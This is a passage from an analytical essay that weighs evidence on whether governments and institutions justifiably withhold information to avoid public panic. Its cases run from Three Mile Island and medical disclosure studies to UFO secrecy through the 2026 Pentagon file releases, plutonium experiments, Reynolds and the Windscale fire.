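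After the disaster, the Thai government removed the department's head and put Smith in charge of building a warning system. Smith also led the inquiry into whether the department had failed in its duty. According to The Thaiger's *Tsunami blame report to be buried*, he said he would not publish the findings because relatives of dead tourists were suing the government and could use them in court. He described this as patriotism. Officials had earlier condemned Smith for frightening the public, and now he was withholding information from it himself, though he did so to protect the government from liability and did not claim that anyone would panic.

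### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and part of the core melted. Clarke writes that the utility's representatives failed to tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern".

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the utility lost its credibility with officials and journalists within three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. But some of what looked like concealment was probably not deliberate. The commission also found that official sources were often confused or ignorant themselves. Neither the company nor the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made specific plans for informing the public.

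On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, this covered about 3,400 people, while Three Mile Island Alert's *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island* puts the number at 5,000. Estimates of how many people left range from 140,000 to 200,000, roughly 30 to 60 times as many as the governor had advised to go. One study found that half of them travelled more than 85 miles.

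A defender of secrecy could fairly cite this as evidence that the utility was right to expect people to overreact. A limited warning set off a huge evacuation from an accident whose main health effect turned out to be mental stress.

But people were reacting to more than the warning. For two days they had heard reassurances that later proved wrong, and in a survey that Cynthia Flynn conducted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, most of those who left gave confusing information as one of their reasons. The governor's advice was also hard to follow literally, because it applied to a four-year-old but not a seven-year-old, and few parents would split up their children on that basis. The President's Commission found that the sources quoted in the press made more reassuring statements than alarming ones, so the press was not simply spreading alarm.

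The utility's attempt to keep people calm failed, and it made the utility's later statements less useful when residents badly needed information they could trust. The case can't show how many people would have left if the utility had been candid and they had trusted what they heard.

### An asteroid's odds, published daily

Astronomers took the opposite approach with 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to destroy a city. By late January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. An international warning network then issued a public notice, and NASA and the European Space Agency kept publishing new odds as observations came in. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Two days later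 it was 0.28 per cent, and by 24 February it was about 0.004 per cent.

Rising odds of an impact are normal even for an asteroid that is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line a million kilometres long at some point. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and lies on that line, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 per cent. When the next observations shorten the line again, the Earth will most likely fall outside it, and the chance will drop to almost nothing. The space agencies explained this publicly while the odds were still rising.

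An official worried about alarm could have argued for waiting a month, and by then there would have been nothing to announce. But secrecy would have been difficult, because astronomers around the world share their observations openly and anyone with the right software can calculate the odds.

The news about the asteroid produced a lot of headlines and jokes but no visible disorder. This is only weak evidence that people take bad news well, because the impact was almost eight years away, the asteroid was always very likely to miss, and nobody had to do anything. The case is more useful as an example of changing one's mind in public. The astronomers published an estimate every day and said they expected to revise it, whereas the Thai forecasters were afraid to give a warning that might prove wrong.

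### Patients and bad news

Doctors have tested the belief that people are not ready for full information more directly than governments have. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported a survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital, in which 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital in Rochester, New York, and published the results in 1979. Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients.

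The reversal is less clear than it looks because the two surveys covered different hospitals, most of the Rochester staff didn't answer, and treatments and attitudes to patients' rights had changed in the meantime. Neither survey measured how patients reacted. Doctors in both surveys said they had based their policy mainly on clinical experience, but experience can't have shown nearly all the doctors in one survey that patients shouldn't know and nearly all those in the other that they should. Doctors who almost never told patients also had little chance to see how patients took the news. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were relying on emotional conviction instead of proper studies.

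The REVEAL trial, which Robert Green and colleagues published in 2009, studied how people react to learning their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. One version of the APOE gene, ε4, raises that risk. No treatment could prevent the disease at the time, so learning that one had ε4 might seem only to hurt. The researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's, and randomly chose 111 to learn their result and 51 not to. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, people with ε4 were more distressed than people without it, but even the bad news did little lasting harm on average.

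The participants had volunteered, received genetic counselling, and passed a screening for severe anxiety or depression. Those who were more distressed before the test were more likely to struggle afterwards. The trial therefore supports telling people who want to know, with help available, but it provides little evidence about how people would react to an announcement that reaches everyone at once.

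Later studies have mostly had similar results. In 2020 Joshua Grill and colleagues reported on about 1,700 older people without cognitive impairment who had learned the result of a brain scan for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. Soon afterwards, those with raised amyloid showed no more anxiety or depression than the others.

One important exception is a 2014 study of 144 healthy older adults by the psychologist Tara Lineweaver and colleagues. Some participants knew whether they carried ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among carriers, those who knew judged their own memory more harshly than those who didn't, and did worse on a memory test. Knowing apparently made them perform worse, even though they had understood the result correctly. The study was small, but it found an effect that measuring mood alone would have missed.

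### Openness, uncertainty and trust

People who withhold information often fear that candour will reduce trust in them. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021, in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring texts about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read texts that openly described its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague texts didn't make people more willing, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

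A health ministry that cares only about how many people get vaccinated this month has a reason to keep quiet about drawbacks, and fewer vaccinations can mean more deaths. The case for openness depends on trust helping later, for example when the ministry recommends the next vaccine. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it because they measured attitudes only straight after reading.

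Admitting uncertainty by giving a numerical range seems to reduce trust only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. People noticed when a figure came with a range, but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal statements that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more than ranges did. In 2023, John Kerr and colleagues reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with more than 10,000 people in several countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and made no difference to trust in the source.

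In a 2022 paper, Kerr and a different group of colleagues also compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits. British readers found the balanced message about vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. People who started out sceptical or neutral particularly preferred the balanced messages. The persuasive message about nuclear power still won more support for the technology, even though readers trusted it less. One-sided messages may therefore work, at least for a while, for officials who want agreement more than trust.

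None of these experiments tested how people react when they discover that someone deliberately withheld information from them. The best evidence comes from history. For 40 years, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, and denied them treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972. Marianne Wanamaker and Marcella Alsan (2018) compared groups of Americans by race, sex and distance from Tuskegee, and found that after the exposure, older Black men living closer to Tuskegee trusted doctors less, used less medical care and died sooner. They estimated that the exposure cut the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years.

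That estimate depends on statistical assumptions that other researchers can dispute, and Tuskegee was far worse than a delayed warning. Still, the estimate points to a harm that people who withhold information tend to leave out when they compare disclosure with silence. If a secret may come out, the harm of silence includes what people will do once they stop believing the institution, which may hurt others who had nothing to do with the secret.

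### When accurate news does harm

Quarantelli's review leaves out financial panics, which are the strongest evidence on the other side. Suppose a bank has 100 customers with £1,000 each. It has lent out most of the money, and could raise only £70,000 today even if it used all its cash and sold its loans in a hurry. If more than 70 customers ask for their money, those at the back of the queue get nothing today. A customer who expects a run should therefore join it, even if the bank would be sound without one.

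Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The bank's weakness was real, but most of the relevant losses had already appeared in its published accounts without causing a run. Regulators then publicly guaranteed all its deposits. As with the secret bank loans of 2008, it is unclear whether openness with a guarantee would have worked at the start.

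News of a small shortage can also turn it into a large one. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that the COVID-19 lockdowns brought plenty of fear but no looting or unrest. That seems broadly right about violence, but people did empty shops of toilet paper. In September 2021, British news media reported that BP was short of tanker drivers and had closed a handful of filling stations. Drivers responded by rushing to fill up, and within days about two-thirds of the nearly 5,500 independent stations represented by the Petrol Retailers Association had run dry, even though Britain had enough petrol at its refineries.

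Evacuations can cause similar harm. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, a few weeks after Katrina, more than two million people left the Houston area, many from places that were not at risk. Traffic stood still for hours in extreme heat. Most disaster researchers would not call this panic, but about 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire.

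In each of these cases, one person's precaution made other people worse off. A driver who fills a half-full tank leaves less petrol for a nurse, whereas a tourist who walks up a hill after a tsunami warning doesn't endanger anyone else. Whether people's precautions harm others seems a better guide to when disclosure is dangerous than any general opinion about whether the public is calm. It also suggests remedies that don't involve secrecy, such as deposit guarantees, limits on purchases, and evacuation by zones so that people nearest the coast leave first.

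News coverage of suicide can influence people who are already vulnerable. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the weeks after media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. Some of the increase may have other causes, but the pattern appears in many countries.

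News coverage of suicide is probably the best-supported example of true information harming members of its audience. The usual remedy is to report the death carefully rather than withhold it. The World Health Organization's guidelines ask journalists to leave out details of the method, avoid sensational headlines and say where people can get help. After Viennese newspapers adopted similar guidelines in 1987, suicides on the city's underground fell sharply.

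### Dangers without precedent

Most of this research is about dangers, such as fires and floods, that almost everyone understands and has some idea how to respond to. These disasters usually happen in one place, with help arriving from outside, and end within days. News that a new technology might threaten everyone, or that humanity isn't alone, would have none of these features. People might not flee, but the news might still change how they save, vote or raise children over many years, which interviews after a tornado can't measure.

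Polls about news of alien life don't show how people would actually react, because they record only how people expect to react. The disaster studies rely on survivors, who may remember their own conduct as better than it was. The two radio broadcasts are also poor evidence, because most listeners never believed them.

The closest thing to a realistic test was a false alarm in Hawaii. On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Hawaii had been preparing for a possible North Korean attack, but hardly anyone there had faced a nuclear warning that seemed real.

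People were terrified, and some drove dangerously fast to reach their families, but there was no general breakdown of order. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied Twitter posts from the time and found people trying to check the alert, passing it on and expressing fear. After the correction, people expressed anger and distrust of the authorities, and complained that they hadn't known what to do or where to shelter.

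## UFO secrecy from 1953 to the file releases of 2026

US officials have worried since the 1950s about how the public would react to reports of flying saucers, though nobody has yet had to announce that humanity isn't alone. Some officials argued in writing that the public wasn't ready, and the government later released much of what they wrote. This makes unidentified flying objects (UFOs), which the government now calls unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), a good subject for comparing the argument with what happened afterwards.

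### The Robertson Panel

On two weekends in July 1952, radar screens in Washington showed unidentified blips. The Air Force sent up interceptors, which found nothing, and the story made headlines across the country. The cause was probably temperature inversions, layers of warm air that bend radar beams, but the White House wanted an explanation. The CIA formed a study group and then asked five outside scientists to review the evidence, according to *A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history based on the agency's files.

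The five scientists met in January 1953 under the physicist H. P. Robertson and spent 12 hours on the subject. They concluded that the objects posed no direct threat and that most sightings had reasonable explanations. For example, they thought the bright dots in a well-known film from Tremonton, Utah, were probably seagulls reflecting sunlight. They found no evidence of visitors from space.

The CIA's *Report of Meeting of Scientific Advisory Panel on Unidentified Flying Objects* (1953) lists three dangers posed by UFO reports. Air defence staff might misidentify real enemy weapons, worthless reports might clog the channels needed for warning of an attack, and the public might be prone to "mass hysteria", which an enemy could exploit. In its formal conclusions, the panel warned that hostile propaganda could produce "hysterical behavior and harmful distrust of duly constituted authority".

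The fear that UFO reports would clog official channels can be checked against the number of reports. About 1,900 came in through those channels in 1952, or roughly five a day. That average seems manageable, but reports arrived in waves, and even a brief overload could have made the warning system fail when it was needed.

The fear of mass hysteria is the argument that the public is not ready, and the panel had much less evidence for it. Its members were physical scientists with no special knowledge of crowds, and their report describes no case in which saucer stories had caused hysteria. They suggested consulting Hadley Cantril, a psychologist who had written a book about the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened far fewer people than newspapers claimed.

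The panel recommended a public programme of "training and debunking". Television, films and magazine articles would present puzzling sightings and then explain them, on the theory that sightings, like conjuring tricks, lose their appeal once people know the explanation. The panel mentioned that Walt Disney's cartoon studio could help. The plan would have told the public more about individual sightings, although its purpose was to make people lose interest. William Garland, an Air Force general who attended, wanted the government to declassify as many sighting reports as possible.

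The panel's more troubling advice was that officials should watch civilian saucer clubs, because the clubs might influence "mass thinking" and be used for subversion. It expected the education programme to take at least 18 months to two years, after which the dangers should have mostly gone. Officials who say the public isn't ready rarely give even a rough timescale like this.

The panel's members were worried about false reports, although people sometimes cite the panel as proof that the government hid the truth about aliens to prevent panic. The members briefly discussed what a real discovery would mean, and they disagreed. The CIA's *Scientific Advisory Panel on Unidentified Flying Objects Report* (1953), in a copy that shows the speakers' names, records that Samuel Goudsmit and others thought alien artefacts would be no cause for alarm and that scientists could study them like cosmic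 rays. Robertson thought they would be of immediate and great concern to every country. Neither side proposed concealing such a discovery.

### How the CIA hid its own part

The CIA kept the panel's report and its own sponsorship of the panel secret. Its reasoning went back to 1952, when Edward Tauss, who led an early review of the sightings, urged the agency to hide its interest from the press and the public "in view of their probable alarmist tendencies". Tauss expected people to treat the CIA's interest as confirmation that UFOs were real.

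Some secrecy was reasonable in 1953, since a document about overloading American air defences could have suggested the tactic to the Soviet Union. The case for hiding the CIA's role in convening the panel is weaker, because it is harder to see how an enemy would have gained from knowing it. In 1956 a former head of the Air Force's UFO project revealed that the panel had existed. The CIA then prepared a version of the report that left out its own role and any mention of psychological warfare. It refused to release the full text in 1966, and gave a copy to a private UFO group only in 1975, about 20 years after the panel had expected the danger to pass.

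This policy made ordinary facts look suspicious, as a minor case from 1955 shows. Two elderly sisters in Chicago reported that they had taped a coded message from space. CIA officers collected the tape, and the agency found that it was Morse code from an American radio station. When Leon Davidson, a chemical engineer who studied UFOs, asked about it, the Air Force falsely told him that the man who had collected the tape was one of its own officers. A CIA officer then visited Davidson in an Air Force uniform, and later told him that the tape and notes no longer existed. Davidson correctly concluded that he was getting a runaround, though the only secret was that the man who had collected the tape worked for the CIA.

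The CIA had a much better reason to hide the U-2, a spy plane it began testing in 1955. The U-2 could fly at 60,000 feet, while most airliners then flew between 10,000 and 20,000. The first ones were silver and caught the sun at dawn and dusk, so from the ground they sometimes looked like fiery objects. The Air Force's UFO investigators checked reports against the CIA's flight records. When a U-2 was responsible, they often told the public that the cause was something natural, such as ice crystals.

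Haines cites later estimates by CIA officials that spy planes accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. These estimates are open to some doubt because they come from people who worked on the planes, and UFO researchers have disputed them. But the Air Force did deceive the public, and Haines writes that it meant both to calm fears and to protect the spy plane project. He thinks the deception was perhaps justified but fed later conspiracy theories.

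Protecting the plane from the Soviet Union was the stronger of these reasons, but it did not last long, because the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and the plane became famous. Haines's account appeared 37 years later. False explanations also damage trust in a way that silence doesn't. Once people learn that investigators sometimes invented a natural cause, they have less reason to believe them in the many cases where the cause really was natural.

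Releasing documents late did not repair the damage. After a lawsuit, the CIA searched its files and in December 1978 released most of the 355 UFO documents it found, withholding 57 on national security grounds. The papers showed only a low level of interest after 1953, but *The New York Times* reported that they confirmed intensive government concern, and the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, asked his senior staff, "Are we in UFOs?" By the 1980s, according to Haines, officials were deliberately keeping few files on the subject to avoid creating records that might mislead the public if released. This extended the readiness argument from withholding records to not creating them, which left little for later generations to declassify.

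### The Brookings proposal

In 1959 NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, to plan research on how space exploration might affect society. The resulting report is the other document that people often cite as evidence of a policy of concealment. Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life* notes that two of the report's 186 pages concern contact with aliens.

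Those pages recommend studying how peoples and their leaders had behaved when they faced dramatic and unfamiliar events. According to daviddarling.info, an online encyclopedia, the research would also cover how best to tell the public about contact with another intelligence, or whether to withhold the news. The pages note that some societies had fallen apart after meeting unfamiliar ones, but they leave open whether news of contact should be withheld.

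*Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960) states that it raises questions and does not try to predict what would happen. It proposed no research on face-to-face meetings with aliens because it held that such a meeting would change the world too much for the research to be worthwhile. The report contains a concern that could be used to justify secrecy, but no evidence that the public would react badly.

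### Claims of hidden craft

The strongest recent allegations come from former insiders. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked with the Pentagon's UFO task force, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. He said he had learned through his work of a decades-old programme to recover crashed craft and work out how to copy them, and that officials had refused him access to it. He also said that some of the craft had come with non-human biological material. Grusch had not seen any of this himself and relied on what others had told him. He offered to give Congress more details in private.

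In November 2024 Luis Elizondo, a former Pentagon official, told another House hearing that the United States and some of its adversaries possessed technology that no government had made. Military witnesses have described objects they saw or tracked on instruments, and in September 2025 a congressman played a video that appeared to show a missile striking an unidentified object off Yemen. The accounts and the video are evidence that service members sometimes see things they can't identify, which the government accepts, but they don't establish that anyone has recovered an alien craft. None of these witnesses has publicly produced a piece of such a craft or an authenticated document about one.

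Before Elizondo testified, the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) had investigated claims of this kind. AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) reviewed official investigations since 1945 and drew on about 30 interviews. It found no evidence that any sighting was of alien technology or that anyone had tried to copy such technology. None of the interviewees had first-hand knowledge of the programmes they described.

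AARO's explanations of particular stories are more persuasive than its general denial:

- One interviewee said that a named officer had touched an alien spacecraft. The officer denied it, but said that he had once touched an F-117 stealth fighter. AARO thinks the interviewee could have misconstrued that story, although the officer did not recall their having such a conversation.
- A metal sample said to come from a crashed spacecraft turned out to be an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth.
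- A leaked intelligence assessment of UFOs, supposedly from 1961, was a fake.
- A research institute in Virginia really had studied, between 2004 and 2007, how society might react to an announcement that UFOs were alien. The White House had not asked for the study, as interviewees believed.

In many cases the interviewees named real classified programmes but wrongly connected them with aliens. They were right that the government was hiding something, much like people who reported U-2 flights as UFOs in the 1950s.

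AARO says that it had full, unrestricted access to secret programmes. According to The Electric's *Pentagon report finds no evidence of extraterrestrial activity* (2024), its acting director, Tim Phillips, also said that it found no sign that anyone had improperly withheld information from Congress. But AARO belongs to the department accused of withholding information, and the public can't see the programmes it inspected. Believers can reply that the proof is still classified. They could say this whatever AARO found, so the argument is weak, but the Pentagon's secrecy helps make it possible.

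According to a June 2025 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the review also left out evidence AARO had found that the military itself had spread UFO stories. A retired Air Force colonel admitted that in the 1980s he had given doctored photographs of flying saucers to a bar owner near Area 51, a test site in Nevada, to help conceal work on stealth aircraft. For decades, some new commanders of secret Air Force programmes received a fake briefing about alien technology as a kind of initiation, and many never learned that it was false. The Pentagon told the newspaper that it planned to cover the matter in a later report. If the newspaper's account is right, some sincere witnesses may have been repeating stories that their own government had made up.

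### The releases of 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon and other agencies to start identifying and releasing files about UFOs and alien life. The first batch appeared on a new public website on 8 May. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Begins Release of UAP Files* reported that it contained 161 files and quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that files hidden by classification had "long fueled justified speculation". Haines had reached a similar conclusion about the CIA, though Hegseth used it as a reason to publish.

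The files range from the late 1940s to 2025. ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) found that most of the sightings came from military pilots and many clustered around military operations. This is probably because the best sensors are there. The Pentagon called one report from 2023 among its most compelling. In it, federal officers in the western United States separately described glowing orbs, and one saw "orbs launching other orbs". The batch also included a transcript from 1969 in which the astronaut Buzz Aldrin mentioned a bright light that might have been a laser. None of the incidents involved an apparent threat.

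The release was less complete than the administration's claims of "unprecedented transparency" suggested. ABC News found several documents with entire pages blacked out. An independent website that catalogues the files counted 162, and UFOFILES.WIKI's *UFO Files Released Today* (2026) reported redactions in 108, or two-thirds. Redactions may protect witnesses' names or a radar's capabilities, and the count doesn't distinguish between such reasons. But readers who already suspect a cover-up will be most suspicious of the blacked-out parts.

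Seven more batches had followed by 20 November. The third included the Robertson Panel's papers, most of which had been public for decades, and a slip marking one document officials had removed because it contained restricted information. The sixth, in September, contained documents on what CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026) called a mysterious military programme studying aerospace threats. The eighth had three videos and 40 documents, according to Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026). One document was a CIA briefing from August 1952, written while Tauss was urging the agency to hide its interest in UFOs. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) reported that officials were already working on the next batch.

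### What the polls show

Two months after the first release, 78 per cent of Americans told Gallup they thought the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling them, compared with 68 per cent in 2019 and 71 per cent in 1996 (*Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens*, 2026). A CBS News poll in June 2026 had put the figure at 84 per cent.

The polls can't show that openness backfired, because Gallup had last asked the question in 2019. Opinion may have shifted long before any files appeared, either after the congressional hearings or for reasons unrelated to UFOs. Measuring the effect of the release would have required polling people just before and just after it, and preferably comparing people who had seen the files with similar people who had not.

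Gallup's question is also a poor measure of distrust. The government did know more than it was telling in July, when it was blacking out pages and promising more files, so even someone who believed the Pentagon could answer yes.

Belief in alien visitors did not grow along with suspicion. In July, 37 per cent of Americans thought that some UFOs were alien spacecraft, compared with 41 per cent in 2021, a fall small enough to be due to chance. Another 49 per cent thought that human activity or natural phenomena could explain every sighting, and 13 per cent had no opinion. Since 78 per cent thought the government was holding something back, at least 41 per cent must have thought so without saying that any UFOs were alien. Many of them may have been thinking of secret aircraft, embarrassing mistakes or ordinary bureaucratic habit, and the history of the U-2 gives them some support.

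### What the releases test

Nobody has reported a panic over the files, although the government did almost the opposite of what the Robertson Panel had advised. This is evidence against one version of the panel's fear. The panel wanted officials to strip UFOs of their special status and "aura of mystery", but in 2026 the Pentagon gave them a dedicated website and described some cases as compelling. By the third release the site had received more than 1.7 billion hits, according to the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. One visitor can generate many hits, but the site clearly drew a lot of interest.

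The panel's defenders could answer that a flood of saucer reports might have done harm in 1953 that it wouldn't do now. Americans then feared a surprise nuclear attack by bombers, and air defence depended partly on volunteers watching the sky. The releases do not settle whether such a flood would have done harm at the time.

The 2026 file releases do not show how people would react to confirmation of alien life, because they did not confirm it. A calm response to unexplained orbs is to be expected from people who have heard similar stories all their lives.

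The best evidence of how the public would react to a real discovery of extraterrestrial life comes from a 1996 announcement. In August of that year, NASA scientists said that a meteorite from Mars contained possible traces of fossil microbes, and President Clinton spoke about it at the White House. The announcement caused excitement and a long scientific argument, but no unrest. Most scientists now doubt that the traces came from anything living.

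In 2018 the psychologist Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues studied reactions to this kind of news more systematically. They wrote that empirical research on such reactions was practically non-existent, 58 years after Brookings had proposed it. They asked 501 people online to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react if scientists discovered alien microbes. Another 256 people responded to a real newspaper article about either the Martian meteorite or the creation of synthetic life in a laboratory. The researchers then used software to count words expressing positive and negative emotions in the responses.

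Positive words clearly outnumbered negative ones in both studies. The meteorite article drew a more positive response than the one about synthetic life, so the response was not just general enthusiasm for science. Participants also expected humanity to react less positively than they would themselves, which resembles the common belief that other people panic. An official who relies on that belief will probably expect a worse reaction than people would report for themselves.

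These results support only limited conclusions. The participants were American volunteers writing a few sentences at a computer, and counting words can miss what someone means. Kwon and colleagues also did not ask about a signal from another civilisation, which would raise questions about that civilisation's intentions that fossil microbes don't.

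## What declassified records show about the reasons for secrecy

Officials usually say that a secret protects national security. They rarely write down that they are hiding something because of how people might react, although the CIA did so about UFOs. Outsiders can check the stated reason only once the internal papers are released, often decades later. In several famous cases, the papers show that officials had a different reason. In others, including the greatest secrets of the Second World War, national security was the real reason.

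### Plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic bomb programme injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the programme in January 1947 and had to decide whether to release the results. Hymer Friedell, a senior wartime medical official, had recommended declassifying a report on two Chicago patients because it contained nothing that the secrecy rules protected.

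The AEC refused. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which reported in 1995, found the reasons in a once-secret document from February 1947. As ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* recounts, a declassification officer warned that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public. The officer also feared a "devastating lawsuit" because the report didn't mention whether the patients had consented.

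On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) instructed staff to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The full memo, reposted in *U.S. AEC document* (2012), has two paragraphs and doesn't mention an enemy. It exempts papers on medical treatment with radioactive materials, which would have reflected well on the AEC.

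That summer, division heads at Argonne National Laboratory advised that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still withheld them, on the grounds that the injections were not meant as treatment. Its general manager had recently required that experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and that doctors record the patients' consent. The AEC applied these ethical rules to earlier secret experiments too, and was willing to declassify only those that met them.

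The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) publicly maintained that it should keep secret only what national security required. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the AEC's internal guidelines also protected the government's "prestige". Public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical papers before release until at least 1949. One medical adviser combined the readiness argument with self-protection, proposing to release certain papers only if they would not cause "mass hysteria" or adverse claims against the AEC.

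ACHRE notes that some officials may have sincerely believed bad publicity could endanger national security, for instance by turning people against the weapons programme. But by that reasoning, any embarrassment to an important agency is a security matter. The committee also found that some of the secrecy was justified and that the government rarely classified the existence of human radiation research after about 1950.

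The 1947 prediction about lawsuits came true in 1996, when the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Nearly all of them had died by then. A 1950 report on the injections had become the basis for widely used safety procedures, but the public couldn't get it until 1971. Most Americans heard about the experiments only in late 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients and the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began opening the files.

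AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and later dishonesty. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and would be little comfort to people whom doctors had injected without their consent.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming that the report contained information about the plane's secret mission and equipment. It wouldn't let the trial judge read the report privately either, so he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

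The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (Vinson, 1953). It recognised a "state secrets" privilege and held that judges should not always insist on seeing a document before accepting that it is too sensitive to disclose. The justices had not read the report themselves. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the crash report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*, and an heir of one of the victims came across it in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details. The rest explained how negligence had caused the crash, with errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

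The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had lied. The Third Circuit ruled against them in *Herring v. US* (2005), holding that they had not shown perjury because the Air Force's claim could be read as covering the workings of the B-29. The B-29 was an important bomber in 1950, so details that look harmless now that it is obsolete may have been sensitive then. But that doesn't explain why a judge couldn't have read the report in 1950, or why the Air Force couldn't have removed the technical details and handed over the rest.

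Nobody can prove that the Air Force was trying to hide its negligence, but the privilege kept that negligence from being exposed, whatever the motive. The Reporters Committee counts at least 900 cases in which the government has since relied on the same privilege. Louis Fisher (2007), a specialist in presidential power, objects to courts automatically accepting such claims from an interested party. He discusses suits over warrantless surveillance and the treatment of terrorism suspects. Judges who accept a claim without examining the evidence cannot tell a case like *Reynolds* from one in which disclosure would help an enemy.

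### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in northwest England, and released radioactive material over the countryside. The authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms, so the public knew about the accident and the most urgent danger to health. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report by the physicist William Penney, who had investigated the fire in ten days.

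When members of Parliament asked for the findings of Penney's committee, Macmillan replied that the report was "very technical, and not very easy for a layman to follow" (Hansard, 1957). Macmillan was also a layman, but he had no trouble following it. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) reports that the official historian Lorna Arnold later found his copy, with notes in red on every page. On 8 November Macmillan promised the country the "fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957) and published a less technical version that the committee had prepared.

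Macmillan's private reasons were different. He thought the report criticised the Atomic Energy Authority enough to shake public confidence in the nuclear programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He was also about to renew Britain's wartime nuclear partnership with the United States, and feared that the report would help Americans who opposed it. When the papers came out in January 1988, the Authority's secretary told Reuters that the American reaction had been the main concern. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported that British officials had given information from the inquiry to an American atomic energy team. American specialists could therefore learn things kept from British voters, presumably because Macmillan did not need to win those specialists over.

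The policy may have worked. Britain and the United States signed their nuclear weapons agreement in 1958, and it remains in force. No one can say whether the agreement would have survived publication.

The secrecy was hard on the reactor's staff. The published account blamed the accident partly on their "faults of judgement", while Penney's full report strongly criticised how the Authority had organised the work. The man in charge of the operation that started the fire had only a memo of fewer than a hundred words as written guidance. Newspapers looked for culprits, and at least one named somebody who had been absent throughout. Arnold thought that the accident had become inevitable and that the staff had responded with outstanding courage.

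A government minister said in 1988 that the newly released records contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public (Hansard (1988)). That may be nearly true of the physics, because the public account summarized reasonably well how the fire had started. But that account was unreliable about who was responsible.

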